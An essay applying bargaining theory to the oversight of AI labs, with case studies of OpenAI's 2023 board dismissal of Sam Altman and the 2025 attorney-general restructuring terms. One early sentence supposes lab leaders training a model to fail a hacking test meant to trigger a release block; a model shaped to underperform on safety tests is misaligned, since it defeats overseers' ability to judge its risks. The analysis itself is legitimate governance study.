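The wording of a threat matters because once the threat has failed to deter, both sides would like an excuse not to carry it out. In 1950, the American agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. It had not fixed the amounts they would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether it kept its word, and Schelling says the promise "suffered from implausibility". A promise to stop "unsafe" releases has the same weakness. A rule barring any model that passes a particular hacking test is easier to enforce. However, it covers less of what the overseer fears,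 and lab leaders might train a model to fail the test.

### Legal power without the facts

Even a well-designed threat is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know when to act. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as its management. They face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates them.

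The principal and the agent can both investigate, and more effort gives each a better chance of learning what every project is worth. If the principal learns this, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the agent learns it, the agent recommends its own favourite and the principal approves, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The agent then has real authority, even though it has no legal right to decide.

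Before the cost of investigating, the principal can expect a payoff of

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Here E is the probability that the principal is informed and e the probability that the agent is. B is the value to the principal of her favourite project, and α is the average fraction of that value she gets from the agent's favourite. If B is 100, E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.4, the principal's choice prevails 20% of the time, the agent's prevails 72% of the time, and nothing happens in the remaining 8%. The principal's expected payoff is then 48.8. If she were informed 60% of the time and e stayed at 0.9, her payoff would rise to 74.4 without any increase in her legal powers.

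Aghion and Tirole find that agents gain real authority when the principal has too much to supervise or too little time. They remark that company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. A safety committee of part-time directors that first sees a model shortly before its launch is in a similar position.

Management may also have reason to keep the overseer uninformed. In the model, the agent can share information that makes the principal's investigation easier. The agent gains from sharing only if the principal's favourite project would give the agent, on average, a larger fraction of its best payoff than e, the probability that the agent will itself be informed. If e is 0.9, that fraction must be above 90%, so the two must want nearly the same thing. A threat to stop any release after a failed test could therefore backfire in a lab whose leaders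 control what the overseer hears, because they might run fewer tests or play down the failures.

Even an uninformed overseer can credibly threaten to block every release that comes without evidence of safety, if she considers a dangerous release worse than no release. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the principal approves the agent's proposal partly because she likes even the agent's favourite project at least as much as doing nothing. They note that if some project would be worse for her than nothing, she can refuse every proposal until the agent proves that it is not the harmful one. OpenAI's committee delayed releases by requesting data, and those requests may have worked in this way. The threat works only if the overseer can check the evidence.

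### Telling a bluff from a real threat

A credible threat can still fail because the other side doesn't know it is credible. In the earlier example, the overseer valued a release after further tests at 80 and an immediate release at 20, while the leadership valued them at 40 and 90. The overseer could threaten to dismiss the chief executive, which would leave the leadership with nothing. That threat was credible if dismissal was worth 30 to the overseer, but not if it was worth 10.

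Suppose the leaders think these two values are equally likely. Agreeing to the tests gives them 40. Ignoring the threat gives them an even chance of 90 or nothing, which is worth 45 on average, so they ignore it. Half the time, the overseer meant the threat and dismisses the chief executive. The overseer then gets 30 instead of 80 and the leaders get nothing instead of 40, even though both sides acted rationally.

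An overseer cannot make a threat believable just by saying it is serious, because a bluffing overseer would say the same. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, describes two standard ways to signal resolve. One is to sink costs, which means giving up something that cannot be recovered. The other is to tie one's hands, which means arranging to be worse off if one later backs down.

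Sinking costs would not work in this example. A serious overseer gains 50 from being believed (80 instead of 30), while a bluffer gains 60 (80 instead of 20), so the bluffer would match any sum the serious overseer was willing to spend. A public pledge would work if breaking it reduced the overseer's payoff by more than 10. Even an overseer who values dismissal at only 10 would then go through with it rather than back down, so the leaders would not need to know which kind they face.

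CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists public commitments to test AI models as a way of "tying hands", and spending on test facilities as a "sunk cost". It warns that companies may judge the cost of a signal differently from governments. Directors and executives may also judge it differently from each other. A director might regard a broken public pledge as a disgrace, while a chief executive who has seen many companies revise their policies might expect the board to revise its own.

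The two sides may also disagree about what will happen after a dismissal. Staff can make dismissing a leader far less attractive by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in a letter in November 2023. Directors also don't always know what they would do themselves. Schelling suggests that a buyer who vows not to pay more than a certain price may not know what he would do if the seller refused.

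Such uncertainty can cause long delays as well as sudden breakdowns. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) added to a bargaining model the possibility that either party is irrationally inflexible. Ordinary bargainers then have a reason to imitate inflexible ones, and each holds out, hoping the other will give in first. This delay wastes some of what they are bargaining over, but the delay disappears as the probability that either party is inflexible falls towards zero.

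### Experiments on stubbornness and retaliation

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested this theory in the laboratory. Subjects imitated inflexible bargainers, as the theory predicts, but they made aggressive demands more often and stayed in conflict longer than it implies.

Outside options should discourage bargainers from pretending to be stubborn. If leaving is worth more than a stubborn bargainer is offering, the other side will leave, so the pretence gains nothing. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) tested this idea with 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen. Pairs took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% each round. In some groups, a subject had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70%.

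When nobody could leave, 45% of human subjects' opening demands in these groups matched the robots' demands. When either party could end the talks and each would then get a third of the sum, only 13% matched. The average delay between human bargainers fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. But subjects left more often than the theory predicts, sometimes rejecting offers of more than a third because they disliked an unequal split. These breakdowns cost about as much as the shorter delays saved. A board that can easily dismiss a chief executive might likewise face fewer ultimatums but carry out more dismissals that leave both sides worse off.

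In groups without robots, about a tenth of opening demands were above two-thirds of the sum, whether or not people could leave. Heggedal and colleagues infer that people imitate stubbornness only when they share an idea of what a stubborn bargainer would demand.

Other experiments show how the fear of retaliation weakens threats. In a standard design, group members decide how much money to put into a fund that benefits everyone, and can then pay to reduce the earnings of those who gave little. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) also let people retaliate against whoever had punished them. Subjects played in groups of four and started each round with 20 units of money. In groups that changed every round, the average contribution rose by 5%, from 3.59 units without punishment to 3.77 with both punishment and retaliation. When people could punish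 but not retaliate, the average rose by 51%, from 6.9 to 10.4, though only 12 people took part in that comparison. An earlier experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, also without retaliation, found a rise from 3.7 to 11.5. Nikiforakis concludes that people punished less because they feared retaliation, which left others almost free to contribute nothing.

Boards decide as groups, which might make them less vulnerable to retaliation. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, compared individuals with teams of three, using 336 students at the University of York. Punishers gave up one point to take three from their target. Allowing punishment and retaliation did not significantly raise contributions among individuals or teams. People who had punished low contributors suffered about as much retaliation as those who had punished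 generous ones, and the teams' chat logs suggest that retaliation was purely emotional. An overseer should therefore expect some anger even when there are good reasons for a sanction.

Cooperation can survive retaliation. Andrighetto and colleagues found that subjects contributed and earned more when they could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. This suggests that an overseer should discuss its reasons with leaders before imposing a penalty. The evidence is indirect, since the players in these games were equals, had little money at stake, and could not take a company's staff to a competitor.

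### When the overseer is wrong

Binding an overseer to a threat also takes away its chance to reconsider. Schelling argued that no threat is too large to deter if people believe it, because a threat that works is never carried out. That assumes the overseer never punishes by mistake. If an automatic rule relies on a test that wrongly fails 5% of safe models, a lab with 20 releases a year can expect one wrongful penalty a year even if its leaders do everything right. A wrongful week's delay each year would be tolerable, but a wrongful dismissal each year would not. The blocked model might even be safer than the one it was meant to replace.

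Schelling also warned that both sides may bind themselves to incompatible positions. An overseer might announce that a model will not be released until it passes a test, just as the leaders sign a contract to deliver it by a fixed date. Each side might have given way if it had known about the other's commitment in time.

Graduated powers limit the damage from a mistake, and threats of small penalties are easier to believe. These powers are less useful when leaders would willingly accept a small penalty to go ahead, or when the harm comes all at once. For example, publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is a single step that nobody can undo.

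An appeal to an independent reviewer could also correct mistakes, but any way out leaders can see will weaken the threat. The reviewer should therefore answer a narrow question, such as whether the test worked as designed, and leaders should have no say in who is appointed. Aghion and Tirole describe another kind of review, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the decision later at some loss, which she will do only when the stakes are high enough to justify it. This could suit an online product that the company can withdraw, but not published weights.

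Expiry dates limit how long a mistaken hold can last. A hold might lapse after 30 days unless the overseer renews it and gives reasons. But leaders with a good income from existing products may wait out the 30 days instead of running the tests. They would have less reason to wait if the 30 days began only once they had handed over the evidence the overseer asked for.

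## OpenAI's board against its chief executive and staff, November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman without first threatening to do so. They decided in secret and announced the decision as soon as they had told him, so the bargaining began only after they had used their strongest power. Emails, text messages and testimony from the Musk v. Altman trial of 2026 document the next five days in detail.

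### Why the directors acted

Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: the researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the founder of the website Quora. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

McCauley testified that the board was worried about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Some of the directors' examples concerned safety. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the journalist Keach Hagey. Toner and McCauley found out about the launch of ChatGPT from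 screenshots on social media, according to court filings examined by GeekWire. Altman described it as a "research preview" of existing technology.

Toner told The Wall Street Journal that Altman's dismissal was about trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). Trust and safety are hard for an overseer to separate. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure needed leaders who kept the board informed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, directors who cannot believe their chief executive have formal authority over the company but little real authority.

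Sutskever gave his account under oath in October 2025, in testimony posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". This secrecy also left the directors with no chance to check the accusations with Altman or prepare the staff.

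### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed the dismissal and told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday, Murati told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon. According to Lopatto (2026), who reported from the trial, Altman testified that he called the plan to announce his dismissal in a blog post "a terrible way to execute it" and that the directors answered that it was too late to stop. They then announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman lost his board seat and resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers also resigned that day.

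By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and were ready to register it on Monday morning. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman the details.

That weekend, OpenAI's directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. According to Lopatto, Toner testified that the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He recalled that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

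By Sunday, Murati and other executives were pressing the directors to take Altman back and to resign. Fortune (2023) described the resignations as a key sticking point. D'Angelo was looking for a new mix of directors the board could accept. Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that his proposal "doesn't work" and that they needed to prepare for "plan b". *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes these messages, which also indicate that Murati had rehired Altman while she was interim chief. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his team.

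On Monday, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had signed the dismissal four days earlier, also signed. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The two sides agreed on terms on Tuesday. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers would join D'Angelo on the board, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

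### What Microsoft's offer changed

On Friday, the directors had seemed in a strong position. They had the legal right to choose the chief executive, and Microsoft had no vote. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, said a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission.

Altman's outside option was much weaker. He could found a new company, but it would have started without OpenAI's technology or the supercomputers Microsoft had built for OpenAI.

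The staff stood to lose money whether they stayed or left. They had been about to sell shares to Thrive Capital, an investment firm, and possibly to others, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The buyers had not yet paid, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Employees who resigned would also lose their unvested shares. Many were angry, but they had no obvious place to go together.

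Microsoft could give OpenAI's staff an outside option. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported that Microsoft's contracts gave it a licence to OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 Microsoft employees at OpenAI. Microsoft also ran the computers OpenAI used. A team that moved to Microsoft might therefore have continued much of its work with the same colleagues. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the staff, including matching their pay and unvested shares, would cost about $25 billion, or more than $32 million per employee on average.

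Nadella testified that hiring them "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse if they had all gone to competitors. The offer was credible because Microsoft would rather have hired the staff than lost them to Google. The table shows what each party could expect if Altman did not return.

| Party | Before Microsoft's offer | After Microsoft's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | A new company without OpenAI's technology or computers | A laboratory at Microsoft with access to both |
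| Staff | A job at OpenAI with the share sale probably lost, or a search for work elsewhere | A job with Altman, on similar pay |
| Microsoft | A $13 billion investment in a company whose staff might join competitors | A bill of about $25 billion, but with the staff in-house |
| Board | OpenAI under a new chief executive, with most of its staff | OpenAI under a new chief executive, possibly with few staff |

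Microsoft's offer made dismissing Altman less useful to the board, even though the board's legal powers had not changed. It made a mass departure both more likely and worse for OpenAI's mission. Staff who might otherwise have scattered among many employers could now continue together under Altman at a company whose first duty, as Nadella acknowledged at the trial, was to its shareholders.

Microsoft may also have limited the board's search for alternatives. A 2019 OpenAI memo, which GeekWire found among the court filings, gave Microsoft approval rights over any merger. Microsoft could probably have blocked a deal with Anthropic, although Sutskever did not know which obstacles ended the talks.

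The pressure on the board began before Nadella's public offer. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* reports that most employees had posted messages of support for Altman on Saturday night. Altman also wrote that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". But he had known about the new subsidiary since Saturday evening, and he turned down D'Angelo's compromise on Sunday. The outside-option principle predicts that someone who has just acquired a better alternative will refuse the deal offered. The directors may not have known how good his alternative was when they appointed Shear.

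### Whether the staff would have left

The letter's signers wrote that they "may choose to resign", according to a copy obtained by ABC News and quoted by ABC13, which did not bind them to leave. Employees gave up little by signing, and refusing could have been risky. One commenter on *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, an online discussion among outsiders, pointed out that if Altman came back, nobody would want to be among the few who had not asked for his return.

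Business Insider later reported that employees saw Microsoft as slow and cumbersome, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee still in touch with staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

This is good evidence that many employees would rather have worked for Altman at OpenAI than at Microsoft. But the credibility of their threat depended on whether they preferred Microsoft with Altman to OpenAI without him. An employee who cared only about money had little reason to stay at OpenAI under Shear if the share sale was going to collapse and Microsoft would match the pay.

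Each employee's choice also depended on what the others did. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a researcher values a job at Microsoft at 50. She values a job at OpenAI without Altman at 70 if most of her colleagues stay, but only 10 if most of them leave. She would like everyone to stay, but if she thinks the chance of a mass departure is above one third, the expected value of staying falls below 50 and she should leave. So even if many people signed the letter as a bluff, it could have started a real exodus by making a mass departure seem more likely.

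Private messages are better evidence than the letter, because the senders were not trying to frighten the board. On Monday morning, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support and wrote that it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. According to Courthouse News, Nadella also testified that he had worried about employees leaving in large numbers. The researchers who quit on Friday did so before Microsoft had offered them anything.

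OpenAI's staff also had options besides Microsoft. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, described Benioff and Nadella as leading a "feeding frenzy".

It seems unlikely that all 747 signers would have moved to Microsoft. But losing far fewer could have crippled OpenAI, and its leading researchers, who mattered most, could most easily find work elsewhere.

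### The board's break-even point

The directors had to decide how seriously to take the staff's threat to leave without knowing whether they would carry it out. Illustrative payoffs can show how well each outcome would serve the mission: 100 if the board holds out and the staff stay, 10 if it holds out and they leave, and 40 if it negotiates Altman's return.

Let p be the probability that the staff leave. Holding out is then worth

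100(1 − p) + 10p = 100 − 90p.

Holding out is worth 40 when p is two thirds. If the board puts the chance of an exodus at 30%, holding out is worth 73 and it should do so. At 80%, holding out is worth 28 and it should give way. The letter therefore only had to raise the directors' estimate above two thirds to make giving way the better choice.

The break-even point depends on the other values. If the staff would continue the same work at Microsoft with less oversight, an exodus might be worth 0 instead of 10. The board should then give way once the chance of an exodus exceeds 60%.

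Toner seems to have rated that outcome much higher. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. A director who values OpenAI's collapse at 35 should hold out until the chance of an exodus reaches about 92%. One who values it above 40 should never give way. Sutskever said the collapse would "definitely" not serve the mission. This difference may explain why he changed sides on Monday while the other three held out. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", though they may have said so partly to strengthen their position.

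Better terms also make it easier to give way. If Altman's return was worth 20 to the board when it meant removing every director and leaving the dismissal unexamined, the board should have held out unless the chance of an exodus was above 89%. By Tuesday, the terms included an investigation and a seat for D'Angelo. If those terms raised the value of a return to 40, the directors could reasonably have accepted it even if they thought the staff were no more likely than before to carry out the threat in their letter.

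Directors also have personal reasons to settle. Toner said an OpenAI lawyer told her that she would breach her fiduciary duties (the legal duties a director owes the organisation) if she did not resign immediately. A director who fears a lawsuit may concede well before the mission requires it.

### Why the board lost

One view is that the board never had enough leverage. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the revolt against Altman and that Nadella had "forced the board's hand". On this view, better preparation would not have helped. OpenAI's value lay in people who could leave and in computers that Microsoft controlled, and the staff stood to lose a lot of money without Altman whether or not the accusations against him were true. Sutskever's testimony fits this view. He said he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called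 his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary".

Others blame the way the directors handled the firing. Sutskever said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side, look at their personnel files or consult Microsoft. Nadella, who could not get the directors to explain their reasons clearly, called the episode "amateur city".

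The directors' most damaging mistake may have been to rely on Murati. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team so. According to Toner, Murati did not want to be interim chief unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that it needed her support to do so. The directors could have secured her public backing before they voted, or waited if she refused. The board told staff almost nothing about its reasons. McCauley said the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

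The dismissal may also have been a mistake that the staff were right to resist. Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to several of the people named in his memo. He also conceded that he knew only second-hand about one of its accusations, which concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo had needed to go through OpenAI's safety board. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Employees who worked with Altman every day also knew things about him that part-time directors did not. If the board was wrong, the revolt was a useful check on overseers whom nobody could vote out.

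But employees could not weigh accusations they had not seen, and their own money was at stake. Murati's signature is particularly weak evidence that the board was wrong about Altman, because she could have believed much of the case against him and still signed to save the company. She testified that he had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

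Poor preparation probably made the board's weak leverage decisive. The chance of an exodus depended partly on what employees believed about the dismissal, and the directors did little to influence those beliefs. On the illustrative payoffs, they needed only to keep the chance of an exodus below two thirds, which did not require persuading everyone. A clear statement of reasons with Murati's support might have been enough. It would not have saved the share sale, however, so even a well-prepared board could have lost.

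### What the directors obtained

Altman's side saw the investigation as a risk. During Tuesday's talks, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned him, "Your future would be decided by Larry", meaning Summers, and called this "too risky". Altman replied that the arrangement was "bullshit" but that he would accept it to save the company.

Microsoft nevertheless influenced who would oversee Altman. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, answered "strong, strong no" to the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, as a director, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Nadella also objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. At the trial, GeekWire reported, he testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Nadella had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann,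 a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

The limit on Altman's role lasted about three and a half months. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that he would rejoin the board and published a summary of WilmerHale's investigation, which the old directors had won as a concession. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that the law firm found the old board had not realised that dismissing Altman would "destabilize" the company, and had acted without letting him respond to its concerns.

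The nonprofit kept its legal right to dismiss Altman, but only one of the four directors who had used it, D'Angelo, remained on the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

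## State attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave for other jobs. The company's next big dispute was with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had nothing to fear from a walkout. OpenAI wanted to reorganise so that it could raise more money, and the attorneys general could have asked a court to stop it. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, in return for terms that also set the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

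### Why two states had a say

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who the state's Department of Justice notes are "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 after news of OpenAI's planned restructuring, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because the nonprofit holds charitable assets in his state.

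Either official would probably have had to sue to stop the plan. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Bonta to do so, seeking to halt the restructuring, have the charity's assets properly valued, and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. A court might have agreed at least to halt the restructuring. The newsletter Obsolete reports that the judge in Musk's lawsuit thought she could block it if Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Obsolete adds that the attorneys general had the same power and chose not to use it.

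California had also refused Musk's request to sue on the state's behalf. Bonta therefore still decided whether the state would sue, and he could offer not to, which was what OpenAI wanted. Musk's own case continued, and no deal with the states could end it.

### Who could afford to wait

The existing structure gave the nonprofit control of the whole business and capped investors' profits. It stayed in force during the review, so the attorneys general lost little by taking their time. In bargaining terms, this structure was their inside option and a lawsuit was their outside option. This is an interpretation, since neither official has described the talks this way.

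OpenAI had more to lose from delay. Obsolete put the company's projected cash losses at $115 billion through 2029. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta, said that some investors had made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure promptly, and that many others had declined to invest.

The letter also argued that the old structure was worth less to the public than it seemed, because if OpenAI couldn't raise as much as its rivals, companies without a charitable mission would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. An attorney general who accepted this argument would think that each month of review hurt the charity's beneficiaries as well as the company. Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school,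 disagreed. He argued that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise funds. The investors' refusals are some evidence for OpenAI's view, but investors who hope for better terms have a reason to refuse the existing ones.

OpenAI may also have been able to threaten to leave California. Obsolete says OpenAI executives told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave if it didn't get its way. Altman later wrote that he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Leaving would have been a poor option, since Jennings could still have objected and OpenAI would have had to move thousands of jobs. But California cared about the possibility. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed a commitment to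 stay in the state among the concessions he had won. If OpenAI would have stayed anyway, California may have used some of its leverage on a promise of little value rather than on safety.

### From the first plan to the October terms

OpenAI announced its first plan in December 2024, under which a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Former employees helped organise Not For Private Gain, a campaign that wrote to the attorneys general urging them to block the change.

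On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI said it had also consulted civic leaders. The campaign may have influenced the officials, the company or both, but neither account shows how much.

Ten days later, OpenAI answered the April petition, saying that the petitioners wanted to stop a conversion that nobody was now proposing. OpenAI argued that the nonprofit's main assets were its shares in the business and that nobody had diverted them from charitable use. It also rejected any valuation based on Musk's February 2025 offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, calling the offer a sham. To argue that the nonprofit's control had protected the mission since 2019, OpenAI quoted a court brief by former employees who supported Musk's lawsuit.

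The May plan made a lawsuit less attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that an attorney general values the old structure at 70, the first plan at 10 and the May plan at 40, and that suing costs 10. If the state loses, the plan goes ahead. Winning against the first plan would gain 60, so suing is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above one in six. Winning against the May plan would gain only 30, so the chance must be above one in three. The actual chance of winning had probably fallen too, because OpenAI could now say that control wasn't changing hands.

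Even so, the attorneys general won further concessions between May and October. OpenAI had said in its reply that the company's directors would balance the mission against shareholders' interests in the usual way. Under the October terms, the directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The attorneys general may have won these concessions because the review let them keep asking questions while OpenAI's investors waited. They also added pressure in September with a letter about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. They called the deaths "unacceptable" and said their offices would enforce safe deployment.

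Another possibility is that OpenAI agreed to terms that required it to change little. The safety committee already existed, and the agreement describes the committee's right of approval as matching "current practice". Even then, the states benefited because OpenAI could no longer quietly drop the practice.

The table draws on OpenAI's reply and on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compared the old structure, the first plan and the result.

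| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the business through its board | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and can remove directors | Appoints and can remove directors, and approves safety decisions |
| Directors' duty on safety | Mission first | At best, balance the mission against other interests | Balance the mission against other interests | Mission only |
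| Ceiling on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the ceiling | Reportedly about $30 billion | "Significant", with no figure | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold in 15 years |

Whether the attorneys general did well depends on whether one compares the outcome with OpenAI's first plan or with its old structure. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Obsolete compared it with the old structure and described an enormous loss, because the nonprofit gave up all profits above the ceiling.

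Bargaining theory favours the second comparison, because it measures a deal against what each side would have without one, and an opening demand doesn't change that. Without a deal, the nonprofit would have kept the old structure, at least until a court ruled. A company that opens with an extreme plan and then retreats can seem to have conceded a lot and still end up far ahead of where it started. However, if OpenAI was right that the old structure would have left it unable to compete, the nonprofit gave up much less than it appears to have in the table.

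Not For Private Gain warns that the right to extra shares could bias the committee towards releasing models, because it rewards the nonprofit for rapid growth. The old right to profits above the ceiling also rewarded growth, but it had no 15-year deadline.

### What the California memorandum says

Under the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI, only the nonprofit can appoint directors of OpenAI Group for as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up those shares. OpenAI Group also needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing its stated mission, selling the business and creating new shares that can vote on directors.

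The nonprofit can remove directors, but so can shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow shares and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favour. That would be hard to reach, but the required percentage would fall if the company diluted the nonprofit's stake by issuing many new shares.

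Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for safety and security for not expressly covering decisions such as lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict. OpenAI also hasn't said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. Delaying a launch surely qualifies, but signing a military contract or cutting the budget for safety research might not.

What a duty to the mission requires also depends on the mission's wording. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped "safely" from the mission, though it had appeared in every earlier filing. The new wording says only that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The change probably had little legal effect, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and keeps that text in place. But directors who think humanity benefits most from getting AI quickly could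 sincerely use the mission to justify a risky release.

The memorandum also confirms that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI's staff helped set those thresholds, so a committee that could only enforce them would have little independent say. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI must send that contract to Bonta's office but has not published it.

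The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker rights for its Class N shares or a move out of the state. The period starts only when the state has all the information it needs. Notice gives Bonta time to negotiate or go to court before a change that would be hard to undo, though it doesn't give him a veto.

OpenAI expressly accepted the jurisdiction of the Superior Court in San Francisco over disputes about the memorandum. This was a gain for the state because OpenAI's May reply had declined to discuss the extent of California's authority while the talks were friendly, which left the company free to contest it later. But the memorandum sets no fines, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order compliance.

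### Which powers need the state's help

The nonprofit's directors can use most of these powers without asking anyone. They can replace the company's directors, refuse to approve a sale or a change to the charter, and halt a release through the committee.

The company must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much that is, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the safety committee lacks researchers to check the company's test results, it has a legal way to get them, provided the nonprofit's board supports the request.

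But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, so they would often be using these powers against themselves. If the nonprofit's board wanted to dismiss the company's directors for ignoring safety, for example, most of its members would be voting to dismiss themselves. OpenAI says the overlap helps the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids fragmented governance. It probably does prevent pointless disputes between the boards, but it also prevents disputes that an independent overseer ought to start.

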